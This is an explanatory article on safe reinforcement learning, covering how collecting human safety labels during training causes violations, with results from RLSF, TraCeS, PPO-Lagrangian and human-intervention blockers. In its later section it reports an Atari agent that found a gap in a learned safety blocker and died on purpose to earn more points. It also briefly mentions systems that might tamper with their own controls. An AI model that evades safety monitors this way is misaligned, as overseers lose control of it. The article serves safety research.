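# Safety violations caused by collecting human safety labels during training

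## Why must an agent misbehave before a person can label it?

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a score for what it did, and gradually learns to repeat what scored well. Errors in a video game are harmless, but a robot or a car can break things and hurt people while it learns, and the engineers who train it often cannot write down in advance everything that should count as an error. They can instead have a person label the agent's behaviour "safe" or "unsafe" and train the agent on the labels. In the simplest version of this method, the person labels things the agent has already done, so the agent has to do something unsafe before it can learn from a label that the behaviour was unsafe.

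Suppose a robot earns a point for each object it collects on a raised platform with no railing, and its program contains nothing about the ledge. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) simulates a similar case, in which an agent eats apples in an arena without walls and a fall ends the run. For comparison, the study also trained a standard reinforcement learning agent that lost one point for each fall, with no person involved. Even in the best case, that agent fell more than 900 times before it learned not to. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) gives a milder example, a self-driving car that would have to bump into a post to learn not to. If a person's judgment replaced the automatic penalty, the agent would still have to fall before the person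 could label the fall unsafe.

### One round of training

The *reward* is the robot's score for doing the task, here one point per object. The *policy* is the rule that chooses the robot's next action based on what it senses, and training adjusts that rule. A *rollout* is one run of the policy, recorded as a sequence of states (where the robot is and what surrounds it) and actions. The *cost function* is separate from the reward and assigns each state and action a number for how unsafe it is. Nobody has written that function for the ledge, so the developers use labels to estimate it, and the estimate is called the *cost model*.

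*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) describes the training cycle of the algorithm RLSF, and *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) uses essentially the same one. Each round begins by running the current policy for a fixed number of rollouts. In the first round the policy is close to random, and an agent moving at random on the apple platform fell off in about half its runs. The algorithm then picks some of the rollouts to show to a person, who watches each one in full, goes through it again in segments, and marks a segment unsafe if the robot entered an unsafe state at any point in it. Chirra and colleagues prefer yes-or-no labels because people give them more easily and consistently than numbers. The algorithm next trains a neural network, the cost model, to predict the labels from states and actions. It then updates the policy to earn more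 reward while keeping the predicted cost low, and the new policy starts the next round.

By the second round, the cost model can roughly predict where the edge is that the robot fell from. But the new policy moves differently and reaches parts of the platform that no earlier rollout covered, where the model's estimates are unreliable. Chirra and colleagues point out that if the model overestimates the danger of some corner, the policy avoids it and never collects the feedback that would correct the estimate. If the model underestimates the danger, the policy goes there, the person labels what happened, and the estimate improves. The training loop therefore corrects dangerous mistakes by having the agent act on them.

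A person can label a robot's behavior unsafe when it skirts the edge of a platform, before it falls. Rahtz and colleagues told their labellers to give negative scores to states close to the edge. This works because the robot comes near the edge before it falls. Their counterexample is a robot gripping a porcelain cup high above a stone floor, where the cup can go from safe to broken almost instantly, leaving hardly any near misses to label. Even on the platform, a robot that explores near the edge without a safeguard will sometimes fall.

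### The formal objective, and what it leaves out

The standard formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. It asks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \le d .$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at time step $t$, $r$ is the reward and $c$ is the cost function. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later steps count for less. $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ is the average over rollouts of $\pi$, and $d$ is the limit on average total cost.

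Suppose a fall costs 1, everything else costs 0, a fall ends the run, and we ignore discounting. The average total cost is then the probability of falling in a run. A limit of $d = 0.1$ allows a fall in one run out of ten, while a limit of $d = 0$ means the probability of falling must be zero. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls a limit hard when it equals the lowest possible cost, usually zero, and soft when it is higher. It adds that a soft limit lets a policy reach extremely costly states as long as the probability of getting there is small. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a stricter form, which applies the limit at every time step and aims for no collisions, even during learning.

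Keeping cost separate from reward means the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty for falling. When Rahtz and colleagues deducted 5 or 10 points per fall instead of 1, training no longer converged on a working policy. With a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), the designer states how much danger is tolerable, and the algorithm works out the trade-off between reward and cost.

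The formula constrains only the policy that solves the problem. It does not constrain the dozens or thousands of policies that the algorithm tries along the way, and those policies drive the robot while people are labelling. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) defines safe exploration as satisfying the constraint during data collection as well. The labelling loop adds another difficulty because nobody knows $c$, so training has to enforce the limit on a learned estimate $\hat{c}$ instead, as formulated in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026). A cost model that starts with no labels does not restrict the policy in the first round, whatever the value of $d$.

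An agent trained under a "hard constraint" in this literature can therefore still have many accidents. Chirra and colleagues ran seven tasks with the limit set at zero, and in one of them, where the agent circles inside a boundary, the trained policy still broke the rule on about 1.9% of steps. That figure describes the final policy, after all the labels had been collected. An unsafe act that the agent carries out is a *violation*, whether or not anyone labels it, and the harm from violations that occur while people collect labels is the *exposure cost*. In nearly all the published experiments, the "real" environment is a simulator or a game, so the exposure cost is a count of simulated violations.

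### Why nobody just writes the rule down

A height sensor and a line of code would catch every fall from the ledge. Human labels are needed for rules that are hard to check this way, and most of the examples come from driving. Low and colleagues describe a car that leaves its lane. Time spent out of lane is easy to measure, but the same swerve may be fine at low speed to avoid a pothole and unacceptable at high speed on a clear road. Liu and colleagues make a similar point about merging onto a highway, where the right gap between cars depends on speed, congestion and weather. Li and colleagues add manoeuvres that only make passengers uncomfortable, which people judge differently.

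The driving simulator that Chirra and colleagues used includes a coded alternative to human labels, a rule for when one car is too close to another. The rule weights the sideways and lengthwise distances between the cars with four hand-picked constants, puts the result through an exponential and compares it with 0.4. It does not include the weather or the speed of either car, which a person watching the clip would notice without trying.

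The rule could also come from expert demonstrations, but good ones are hard to obtain, and Chirra and colleagues note that a robot arm and a human arm move differently. To give a label, a person only needs to be able to recognise trouble. Rahtz and colleagues assume people can do this. They think the assumption is reasonable for tasks of current practical interest but doubtful for future systems that might tamper with their own controls in ways people fail to notice.

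There is less evidence that the loop can handle judgements of this kind than the motivation suggests. Chirra and colleagues used a script that read the hidden cost function instead of human labellers. Low and colleagues did the same for their main results. They also ran a small human study, with 100 labelled rollouts per training run, but the person judged whether a simulated runner fell within 150 steps, which a few lines of code could also check.

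### Before the act, after it, or without it

A person can give the label at three different moments, and the moment largely decides the exposure cost.

The person can judge an action before the agent executes it, and stop it. If the person is right and quick enough, the robot isn't harmed. However, Kazantzidis and colleagues consider continuous oversight during training an infeasible burden, and impractical wherever operation cannot pause. Some researchers therefore train a *blocker*, a classifier that imitates the overseer's decisions and takes over from them.

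The person can also judge the act after the agent has executed it, as in the loop described above. With this method, called *online label collection*, every unsafe example in the data is a violation that took place.

A person can also label behaviour that the learning agent never carried out, taken either from a *world model*, which is a simulator learned from recorded experience, or from an old recording. Simulated falls hurt nobody, but someone has to supply the recordings. In the apple experiment, human contractors produced them by steering the agent around the platform, and all the violations during training came from the contractors' own mistakes.

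### Two meanings of "offline"

Two papers use "offline" differently. Chirra and colleagues write that feedback must be collected "offline", between training rounds, because the agent may have to act in real time. The person does not have to keep pace with the agent, but the policy in training has still executed every rollout the person sees, so any violation in it has already occurred. Li and colleagues use "offline" for a dataset that people labelled before policy training began, and "online" for the labels they gather later on the current policy's own rollouts. They want those later labels because the policy in training behaves differently from whatever produced the old data.

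So "offline" describes when people give labels in one paper and where the behaviour comes from in the other. Kazantzidis and colleagues use it in both senses. Their simulator learns from an offline dataset of past driving, and their users give feedback offline, on segments of simulated driving rather than live on single actions. A reader can tell whether labels were collected online by checking who executed the rollout and when. By that check, Chirra and colleagues collect labels online, despite their own wording.

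### Violations, labels and hours

A claim that a method is efficient may refer to the violations committed, the labels requested, or the hours people spent. A method can do well on one of these and badly on another. The standard agent on the platform used no labels and no human time, and fell more than 900 times. The method that Rahtz and colleagues proposed had 3 to 20 times fewer violations. It used 700 labels, each a curve that a contractor drew to score a short clip. Labelling took 10 person-hours, about a seventeenth of the human time, and caused none of the violations. The other 160 person-hours were spent on steering to produce the recordings.

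The number of labels doesn't show how much work a person would do, because one label can cover a single step or a whole rollout. In the circling task, Chirra and colleagues showed the evaluator about 890 rollouts and asked for one label on each. In a task where the agent heads for a goal among small obstacles, the evaluator labelled about 7,900 rollouts of 1,000 steps each, step by step, which comes to nearly eight million labels. A script can produce that many, but a person would mark whole stretches of video at once and need far fewer. The study gives no figure for the hours this would take.

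Chirra and colleagues reduce the labelling work by showing the evaluator only rollouts with enough unfamiliar states in them. Their agents generated on the order of 10,000 rollouts per task, and the evaluator saw between roughly 650 and 7,900. But the robot still executed all of them, including any unwatched rollouts in which it fell. Collecting fewer labels can even increase violations, if the cost model improves more slowly and the policy stays unsafe for more rounds. Low and colleagues also present fewer labels as an advance, with averages of about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled rollouts per task on eight benchmarks, against 6,000 or 12,000 for the simple baseline that knows equally little about the constraint. They also report the finished policy's reward and cost from a separate evaluation, which doesn't measure how often the agent broke the rule while it was still learning.

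## How many violations does online label collection cause?

Papers on online label collection rarely report how many violations it causes. They usually test only the final policy, but a count of violations has to include every policy that controlled the robot during training. Published details allow rough estimates for simulated tasks, ranging from about a thousand unsafe steps to several hundred thousand. Agents given the true cost function from the start also commit many violations, so label collection accounts for only part of the total. Nobody seems to have published a figure for that part.

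### Counting violations

Let $v_t$ equal 1 if the agent does something unsafe at training step $t$, and 0 if it does not, according to the true cost function rather than the cost model. If the agent takes $N$ steps in the real environment over the whole of training, its *cumulative violations* are

$$V=\sum_{t=1}^{N} v_t$$

and its *violation rate* is $V/N$. The cumulative count comes closest to the exposure cost: if every violation did the same harm, the exposure cost would be that harm times $V$. The rate makes training runs of different lengths comparable, but a low rate over a long run can still mean a great deal of damage. One violation per thousand steps adds up to 10,000 violations in ten million steps.

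Researchers also differ in what they count as one violation. If a robot crosses a boundary and stays outside it for 100 steps, counting steps gives 100 violations, while counting rollouts gives 1. *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts rollouts, reporting the fraction of training rollouts that contain at least one forbidden action. The two counts agree only when a violation ends the rollout, as a fall from the platform does.

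With a soft constraint, some cost is acceptable, and a researcher may want to measure only the excess. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a fast simulator for comparing constrained algorithms, compute the average overshoot during training as

$$\mathrm{CumViol}(\pi)=\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\big(\hat C^{\pi}(t)-d,\;0\big)\,dt .$$

Here $\hat C^{\pi}(t)$ is the average total cost of a rollout under the agent's policy after $t$ steps, $d$ is the cost limit, and training lasts from step $T_0$ to step $T_1$. A value of 0 means that the average cost never went over the limit. A value of 0.5 means that the excess over the limit, averaged over training, was half the limit.

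The maximum in the formula keeps safe periods from cancelling unsafe ones, because later caution doesn't undo harm the robot has already done. Suppose the limit is 25, and rollouts have an average cost of 45 in the first half of training and 5 in the second. The plain average is 25, which equals the limit and shows no violation. With the maximum, the excess is 20 in the first half and 0 in the second, which averages to 10, or 0.4 of the limit.

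The formula can still miss violations because $\hat C^{\pi}(t)$ is itself an average. If half the rollouts under one policy have a cost of 50 and the other half have a cost of 0, the overshoot is zero. The formula also doesn't count unsafe steps within the limit. Because it divides by $d$, it is undefined when the limit is zero, which is when a single violation matters most. For a hard constraint, the plain count $V$ is the better measure.

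The most common measure is the violation rate of the final policy, computed on test rollouts after training. It shows how safe the finished policy is, but an algorithm can do well on it no matter how many violations occurred during training. For example, *MC-CPO* (2026), which trains a simulated tutoring system, includes a comparison method that trains with no constraint and filters the tutor's actions only at evaluation. During training, this method behaves exactly like the unconstrained one, which violates the constraints in nearly every rollout. If the filter worked perfectly, the finished tutor would still score zero violations.

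### What the RLSF results imply

Chirra and colleagues publish enough detail about RLSF to attempt an estimate. The evaluator labels segments that range from one step to a whole rollout. Long segments save the evaluator work, but their labels don't show which step was unsafe.

A segment is safe only if all its steps are safe, so the obvious approach is to multiply the cost model's probabilities for the single steps:

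$$p^{\text{safe}}(\tau_{i:j})=\prod_{t=i}^{j}p^{\text{safe}}(s_t,a_t).$$

This product approaches zero over a long segment, which makes training unstable. If the model gives each of 500 steps a 99% chance of being safe, the whole segment's chance is less than 1%. RLSF instead copies the segment's label onto every step in it and trains the cost model to predict the copied labels. Every unsafe step is then labelled unsafe, but so is every safe step in the same segment. With enough data, the model's estimate of the probability that a state-action pair is safe approaches the fraction of the pair's appearances that are in segments labelled safe. If a pair appears 100 times, 70 of them in segments labelled safe, the estimate is about 0.7. RLSF treats a step as unsafe when this estimate is below 0.5.

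With ideal data, the cost model can therefore mistake a safe step for an unsafe one but never the reverse. Chirra and colleagues prove that a policy that stays within the limit on this cost model also stays within it on the true cost function. But the proof assumes that the labelled data cover every state and action, including the unsafe ones, so an agent that collects its own data must commit every kind of violation at least once before the guarantee holds. In practice, a neural network generalises from fewer examples, and the guarantee no longer strictly applies.

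RLSF finds rollouts with unfamiliar states by grouping similar states with a hash function and tracking which groups the evaluator has already seen. The number of queries falls automatically as the policy settles. Chirra and colleagues compared this novelty rule with rules that picked rollouts at random or by the cost model's uncertainty. The novelty rule produced the best results and used about 1,950 queries on average, while the others had a budget of 2,000 each.

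The main results cover eleven simulated tasks, seven with a limit of zero and four with a soft limit. The table compares some of RLSF's final policies with the best run of PPO-Lagrangian, a standard constrained algorithm that receives the true cost function.

| Task | Limit | RLSF: reward | RLSF: unsafe | True cost: reward | True cost: unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, circling | 0 | 36.4 | 1.9% of steps | 45.3 | 0.4% of steps |
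| Car robot, circling | 0 | 9.4 | 0.54% | 14.3 | 0.84% |
| Swimmer with a forbidden zone | 0 | 16.1 | 0.01% | 22.6 | 3.91% |
| Running cheetah with a speed limit | 0 | 2,113 | 0.06% | 2,787 | 0.42% |
| Point robot, reaching goals | 40 | 24.7 | cost 35.1 | 26.2 | cost 34.2 |
| Car robot, reaching goals | 40 | 24.3 | cost 41.3 | 27.4 | cost 41.7 |
| Car robot, pushing a block | 35 | 1.5 | cost 27.7 | 3.1 | cost 20.5 |

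In seven of the eleven tasks, RLSF came within about 80% of PPO-Lagrangian's best reward. Two other methods without access to the cost function did much worse, even though the evaluator labelled every rollout for them. In the point robot's circling task, their final policies were unsafe on 11% and 35% of steps. These results are good for RLSF, but they describe finished policies, not violations during training. The evaluator was also a script, and Chirra and colleagues leave trials with real people to future work.

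Training took very roughly 5 to 10 million steps per task, based on about 10,000 rollouts of 500 or 1,000 steps each. If the point robot had broken the circling rule at its final rate of 1.9% throughout training, it would have committed about 95,000 violations. The swimmer, at 0.01%, would have committed about 1,000. These are estimates, and the true totals are probably higher because earlier policies had not yet learned the rule. However, an agent that can barely move may also be unable to break it.

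The numbers are larger in the soft-limit tasks. In one, a point robot reaches goals among obstacles, with a cost of 1 for each collision and a limit of 40 per rollout. Chirra and colleagues show the behaviour of one policy in this task after 20 million training steps, or 20,000 rollouts. At the final average of 35 collisions per rollout, the total would be about 700,000, nearly all within the limit.

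In the driving tasks, the car has to get past a blocked road, change lanes, or overtake a slower car while traffic comes the other way. Driving off the road, going backwards, speeding and coming too close to another car all count as unsafe. Chirra and colleagues found that a randomly initialised policy was "highly unsafe", and every long segment would have contained a violation. The evaluator would then have labelled every segment unsafe, and the cost model could not have learned from the labels which steps to avoid. The script therefore labelled single steps. For the blocked road, it labelled about 6,200 rollouts of 100 steps, or more than 600,000 steps. The final violation rates were close to those of PPO-Lagrangian and far below those of an agent trained on reward alone. Chirra and colleagues plot the violation rates but report no total.

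Chirra and colleagues' experiments also suggest a way to shift some of the harm onto a cheaper robot. They trained a cost model on the simple point robot, leaving the robot's own sensor readings out of the model's inputs, and reused it unchanged to train a four-legged robot on the same task with no new labels. In the circling task, the four-legged robot's final policy was unsafe on 0.18% of steps, compared with 0.63% for one trained with the true cost function, but it also earned less reward. The four-legged robot still had to learn by trial and error to keep the predicted cost down, and they don't report how often it broke the rule during training.

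### Fewer labels do not mean fewer violations

A hypothetical example separates the two quantities. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 steps in each round of training and 30% of the steps in the first round are violations. Suppose also that the labels improve the policy enough to cut the violation rate by a fifth each round. The rounds then contain 3,000, 2,400, 1,920 violations and so on, and the sum approaches

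$$V=\frac{10{,}000\times 0.30}{1-0.8}=15{,}000 .$$

About 13,400 of the 15,000 violations happen in the first ten rounds. If the person labels a random 5% of the rollouts, they see about 750 of the violations, but all 15,000 still happen. A paper that reports only the number of labels would show how little labelling the experiment needed, but not how many violations it caused.

If the researcher halves the share of labelled rollouts to 2.5% and the cost model learns more slowly, so that the violation rate falls by only a tenth each round, the total rises to 30,000. The labeller sees 2.5% of those, which is again 750 unsafe examples, even though the robot commits twice as many violations. Asking for more labels could help if it made the policy improve faster. With 10% of rollouts labelled and a rate that falls by two fifths each round, the total would be 7,500.

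Real violation rates don't fall smoothly to zero. If the rate levels off at 1.9%, as in the point robot's circling task, each round of 10,000 steps adds 190 violations, and 80 such rounds add about as many as the whole early phase did. One reason violations continue is forgetting, where the policy becomes less cautious once its data contains few unsafe examples. RLSF's rounds were larger than in this example, roughly 50,000 steps each, so each percentage point in the violation rate meant about 500 violations a round.

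The labels are only one cause of the improvement, although the example attributes all of it to them. Even an agent with a perfect cost function has to practise before it behaves safely.

### Violations when the cost function is known

If the designer can write down the cost function and give it to the algorithm, nobody has to label anything. The agent gets the correct cost of each step immediately, but only after taking the step. The standard agent fell from the apple platform more than 900 times even though it received an automatic penalty for every fall.

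Algorithms built for constraints do better than a fixed penalty, but they also break the limit during training. Tomilin and colleagues trained four of them with the true cost function for 500 million steps on eight tasks, with a cost limit of 25 per rollout. In a task where a simulated humanoid must run without exceeding a speed limit, all four finished within the cost limit, but three had exceeded it during training. One of these, P3O, exceeded it by more than 25 on average. P3O also learned fastest on average. The fourth algorithm, FOCOPS, stayed within the cost limit throughout, but it barely learned to run, so its humanoid was too slow to break the speed limit.

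Every algorithm committed noticeable violations in two tasks, one where the robot pushes a block to a goal among hazards and one where it circles inside a boundary. Tomilin and colleagues explain that in these tasks the agent has to find out which behaviours are unsafe before it can avoid them. A human labeller faces the same problem, though no labeller was involved here. In two other tasks no algorithm ever went over the limit, but even an agent that ignored costs ended up within it, so those tasks are little use for judging safety.

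*Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Bastani and colleagues, 2021) counts violations directly. It compares PPO-Lagrangian and FOCOPS with a new method, CAP, which plans its actions in a learned simulator and raises the predicted cost wherever the simulator is uncertain. Every method got the true cost from the environment. The table counts the training rollouts in which the agent exceeded the cost limit. The number of rollouts and the shares are calculated from 1,000 steps per rollout.

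| Task | Algorithm | Rollouts in training | Rollouts over the limit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah with a speed limit | PPO, no constraint | 1,000 | 378 | 38% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 108 | 11% |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 203 | 20% |
| | CAP | 100 | 1.7 | 2% |
| Car racing without skidding | PPO, no constraint | 1,000 | 975 | 98% |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1,000 | 101 | 10% |
| | FOCOPS | 1,000 | 581 | 58% |
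| | CAP | 200 | 93 | 47% |

CAP's advantage on the cheetah is large, though the other three methods also had no violations in their first 100 rollouts, because the cheetah had not yet learned to run fast enough to break the limit. On the racing track, CAP's total is low mostly because it trained for a fifth as long, and it still skidded in almost half its rollouts. All 101 of PPO-Lagrangian's violations came in its first 200 rollouts, apparently because it hardly drove after that, and it scored lower than an agent that acts at random. Since an agent that does nothing is usually safe, a violation count needs to be read alongside the reward.

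A limit of zero violations is the hardest to meet. In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) set this limit, gave their algorithm and ten others the true cost function, and trained each for 20 million steps. In a task where a point robot must reach goals among many hazards, their algorithm completed 68% of the last 50 training rollouts without a violation, and PPO-Lagrangian completed 47%. Several algorithms did better, up to 88%, but earned about zero or negative reward. If their algorithm had committed violations in the same 32% of rollouts throughout training, about 6,400 of its 20,000 rollouts would have contained one.

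Wagner and colleagues don't count violations that occur during training. They assume that training takes place in simulation or another controlled setting where accidents do no harm, and they leave safe exploration out of their study. This assumption is fair for a method that only has to produce a safe final policy, but it doesn't hold for a robot that collects its labels in the real world.

### Why the penalty arrives late

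PPO-Lagrangian, which RLSF also uses for its policy updates, enforces the cost limit through a *Lagrange multiplier*, an adjustable weight $\lambda$ on the cost. The algorithm trains the policy to maximise

$$J_r(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big),$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the policy's expected total reward and cost. After each round it adjusts the weight:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\;\lambda_k+\eta\,(\hat J_c(\pi_k)-d)\big).$$

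$\hat J_c(\pi_k)$ is the cost measured in round $k$, and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The penalty grows if the policy went over the limit and shrinks if it stayed under.

The rule raises the weight only after violations have happened. Take a limit of 25, a starting weight of 0, an adjustment size of 0.01 and a policy with a cost of 75 per rollout. The weight is 0.5 after one round and at most 1 after two. Suppose the penalty outweighs the extra reward from unsafe behaviour only once the weight reaches 2. The policy then goes over the limit for at least four rounds before the weight is high enough, and for longer if its cost starts to fall, because a smaller excess raises the weight more slowly.

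Then the weight overshoots. The policy changes only a little with each update, so its cost stays above 25 for some time after the weight has reached 2, and the weight keeps rising until the cost drops below the limit. By then the penalty is too heavy, and the policy becomes overcautious. The weight shrinks in response, possibly too far, and the cost can climb back over the limit. A variant called PPO-PID reduces these swings by also reacting to the size of the current excess and to how fast the cost is changing. Tomilin and colleagues found that it violated less than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated at all, though the two looked similar at the end of training.

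Wagner and colleagues point out that when the cost limit is zero, the penalty weight can never decrease, because costs are never negative. The result depends heavily on the weight's starting value. A low value allows unsafe behaviour until the penalty has built up, while a high value can make the policy so cautious that it never learns the task. A designer who wants few violations during training would choose a high value and accept that risk.

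When the algorithm learns the cost from labels, the multiplier depends on the cost model's predictions. RLSF trains the cost model on the new labels before it updates the policy, so labelling adds no extra round of delay. But if the cost model misses a danger, the predicted cost stays low, the multiplier doesn't rise, and the policy keeps doing the dangerous thing until enough labels have corrected the model.

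### What learning the cost adds

The extra exposure from labelling is the difference between two training runs that are identical except for the source of the cost:

$$\Delta V=V_{\text{learned cost}}-V_{\text{true cost}} .$$

Both counts have to use the true cost function, since a cost model would not detect its own mistakes. The difference should usually be positive, because a cost model with no labels cannot identify unsafe steps in the first round and identifies them poorly for some time after. It could also be negative, because RLSF's cost model tends to classify safe steps as unsafe. In four of the seven zero-limit tasks, RLSF's final policy violated less often than the best PPO-Lagrangian run, while earning less reward. If the cost model starts classifying safe steps as unsafe early enough in training, learning the cost could prevent some violations that training with the true cost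 function would have allowed.

Low and colleagues come closest to measuring the violations caused by online label collection. Their method, TraCeS, learns the cost from labels on whole rollouts. They plot the cost that the agent incurred during training next to the same curve for PPO-Lagrangian with the true cost function. TraCeS starts over the cost limit of 25 and comes down more gradually than PPO-Lagrangian, since it has to learn the constraint first, but it ends within the limit in all the tasks. A simpler label-based method often never gets within the limit, and takes much longer when it does. The area between the TraCeS and PPO-Lagrangian curves would be an estimate of the extra exposure to violations, but Low and colleagues don't compute it. The gap between the two label-based methods suggests that exposure depends heavily on how quickly a method learns the constraint.

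*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* also reports violations during training for a method that has to learn its limits. The method learns a model of which actions the rules permit in each state. Its violation rate is highest early on, while the model is untrained, then falls to near zero. Over training as a whole, the rate stays below that of PPO-Lagrangian. The method blocks the actions that its model rules out instead of penalising them afterwards, so the comparison mixes the effect of learning the limits with the effect of enforcing them differently. The result still suggests that a learned limit with quick enforcement can cause fewer violations than a slow penalty.

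Another way to shrink the difference is to start with a cost model trained on existing comparisons, as Li and colleagues do. In their driving and robot tasks, a script supplies up to 20,000 comparisons per task. Starting this way should spare the agent the first rounds without a cost model, which have the most violations in the hypothetical example above. Violations in the existing data would still count, though, if a real robot had committed them.

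Measuring $\Delta V$ would take little extra work in simulation. The script that simulates the labeller already has the true cost function, so it could score every training step, including those in rollouts it never labels. The result would still make the method look better than it would with human labellers, who can overlook near misses and judge inconsistently from one rollout to the next.

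## Can a person block the unsafe act and still supply the label?

A person can block an unsafe act and still label it if the agent has to submit each action for approval before the environment carries it out. Each block also serves as a label. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) built a training scheme on this idea, called human intervention reinforcement learning. Agents learned to play two simple video games without any violations. In a third game the agent found a gap in the safeguard, and violations also occurred in later experiments in driving simulators and on small test grids.

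### From a blocked action to a blocker

At each step, the agent observes the state $s$ and proposes an action $a$, and a person sees both before the action reaches the environment. If the action is acceptable, the environment executes it and the agent gets its usual reward. Otherwise, the person sends a safe action $a^*$ to the environment instead, and the agent gets a penalty $r^*$ in place of the reward. For example, if the robot on the platform proposes a step over the ledge, the person substitutes a step back, and the robot gets the penalty without going over the ledge.

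The software stores every state $s$ and proposed action $a$ with a yes-or-no label for whether the person blocked the action, so the data include unsafe acts that the agent never carried out. The researchers then pause training and fit the blocker to these labels. The blocker takes a state and a proposed action and estimates the probability that the person would have blocked the action. Once it performs well on held-out labelled examples, it replaces the person for as long as the agent runs.

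A cost model can learn from similar labels, but it affects the agent only through training, so the policy can still take an action that the model rates as unsafe. A blocker stops the action itself. Blocking a safe action loses the agent a little time, while letting an unsafe one through results in a violation. Saunders and colleagues therefore propose starting with a very low threshold for blocking, so that the blocker stops almost anything doubtful, and raising it until the agent can learn the task. When an action was blocked, either the person had fixed a replacement in advance or the agent had to choose again. They didn't train the blocker to choose the replacement, which would have been a harder learning problem.

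Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer would not accept it under any circumstances, even at the start of training. For example, a self-driving car may drive too slowly while it is learning, but it must never hit a pedestrian. Avoiding catastrophic actions is therefore a hard constraint during training as well as afterwards.

### Three video games

Saunders and colleagues tested the scheme on Atari games, where mistakes cause no real harm, so they had to choose which outcomes to forbid. They forbade the agent from moving its paddle near the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting its own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level of Road Runner.

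Two of the researchers oversaw the agents. In each game, one of them watched a new agent for about 4.5 hours, with the game slowed enough for a person to react. The blocker then took over, and the agent trained for another 12 to 24 hours at the usual speed. For comparison, the researchers also trained agents without oversight, and these committed more than 10,000 violations in each game.

With the person and then the blocker in place, the agents committed no violations in Pong or Space Invaders and learned to play well. Saunders and colleagues found no sign that blocking made the games harder to learn, although it meant that the agent's actions didn't always have their normal effect. The Pong blocker also stopped every violation by agents that were not used to train it, including agents with other network designs and one with a different learning algorithm. It also stopped an agent that the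 researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, the agent died about once every 200 frames without oversight. The final version of the blocker reduced this to once every 10,000 frames, but at that rate an agent that trained for 16 million frames would still die about 1,600 times.

### How the Road Runner agent got past the blocker

An agent can score more points in Road Runner by dying at the right moment, because it then repeats part of the first level, where points are easier to earn than on the second. The first blocker stopped the usual way of doing this, and deaths stayed very low early in training. After about 16 million frames, the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed that the agent had learned to run along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the coyote. The blocker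 had presumably been trained on few examples of the bird in that position, and it let the agent be caught.

The agent found this gap without needing to understand the blocker. Its random exploration occasionally produced a death that the blocker failed to stop, the death led to more points, and training reinforced the actions that led to it. Saunders and colleagues compare this to a random search for adversarial examples, which are inputs that fool a classifier. A test on held-out labels from early training can't reveal such gaps, because the agent had not yet reached the unusual positions where they occur.

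The researchers then searched the 20,000 frames of training data for wrong labels, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the blocker. The average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. So a small number of human errors had accounted for most of the remaining deaths, even though the labellers understood the game well. The Space Invaders labels also needed cleaning by hand.

The Pong blocker probably did better because its rule concerns a single strip of the screen, which a few examples can cover. The bird can die in many places, and the agent had an incentive to find them.

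### Why a penalty alone was not enough

In another experiment by Saunders and colleagues, a person blocked the agent's unsafe actions during the first phase, as before, but every later violation went ahead and led to a penalty. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could earn in a whole game, so a violation was never worth it. This agent committed far fewer violations than one without oversight, but its violations did not appear to be falling to zero in any of the three games.

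To find out why, the researchers took the agent that had mastered Pong under the blocker and counted how often it still proposed an unsafe action. One possible cause was that the agent picks its actions at random, using probabilities set by its policy, so an unsafe action with a small probability will occasionally come up. The other was that the agent was forgetting what it had learned as its network kept changing. They could remove the randomness by making the agent always take its most probable action, and could stop the forgetting by setting the learning rate to zero, which freezes the network. The table gives the average number of unsafe proposals per game.

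| How the agent picks its action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the policy's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

With the randomness removed, the agent chose unsafe actions more often while it was still learning. Switching off learning cut the rate by three quarters in one case and to zero in the other. After the agent had mastered the game, the probability that its network gave to an unsafe action kept moving between one in a billion and 0.3.

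Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) had already described this pattern in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*. A neural network learns from recent experience or a sample of past experience. Once an agent avoids a danger, it stops collecting new examples of it, and the old ones become an ever smaller share of the data. The network's estimates for the dangerous states then drift as it trains on other states, until the agent tries the dangerous act again and has to relearn to avoid it. Their example is a self-driving car that would have to hit a few pedestrians periodically to keep learning not to.

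One demonstration of the problem uses a game simple enough to solve by hand. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right and can step left or right. The reward increases with height, but a player who goes too far right falls off. The best strategy is to step left above some height and right below it. A standard agent learned this quickly, then went back to always moving right and kept dying periodically for as long as training continued. Sampling its past falls from memory more often didn't solve the problem.

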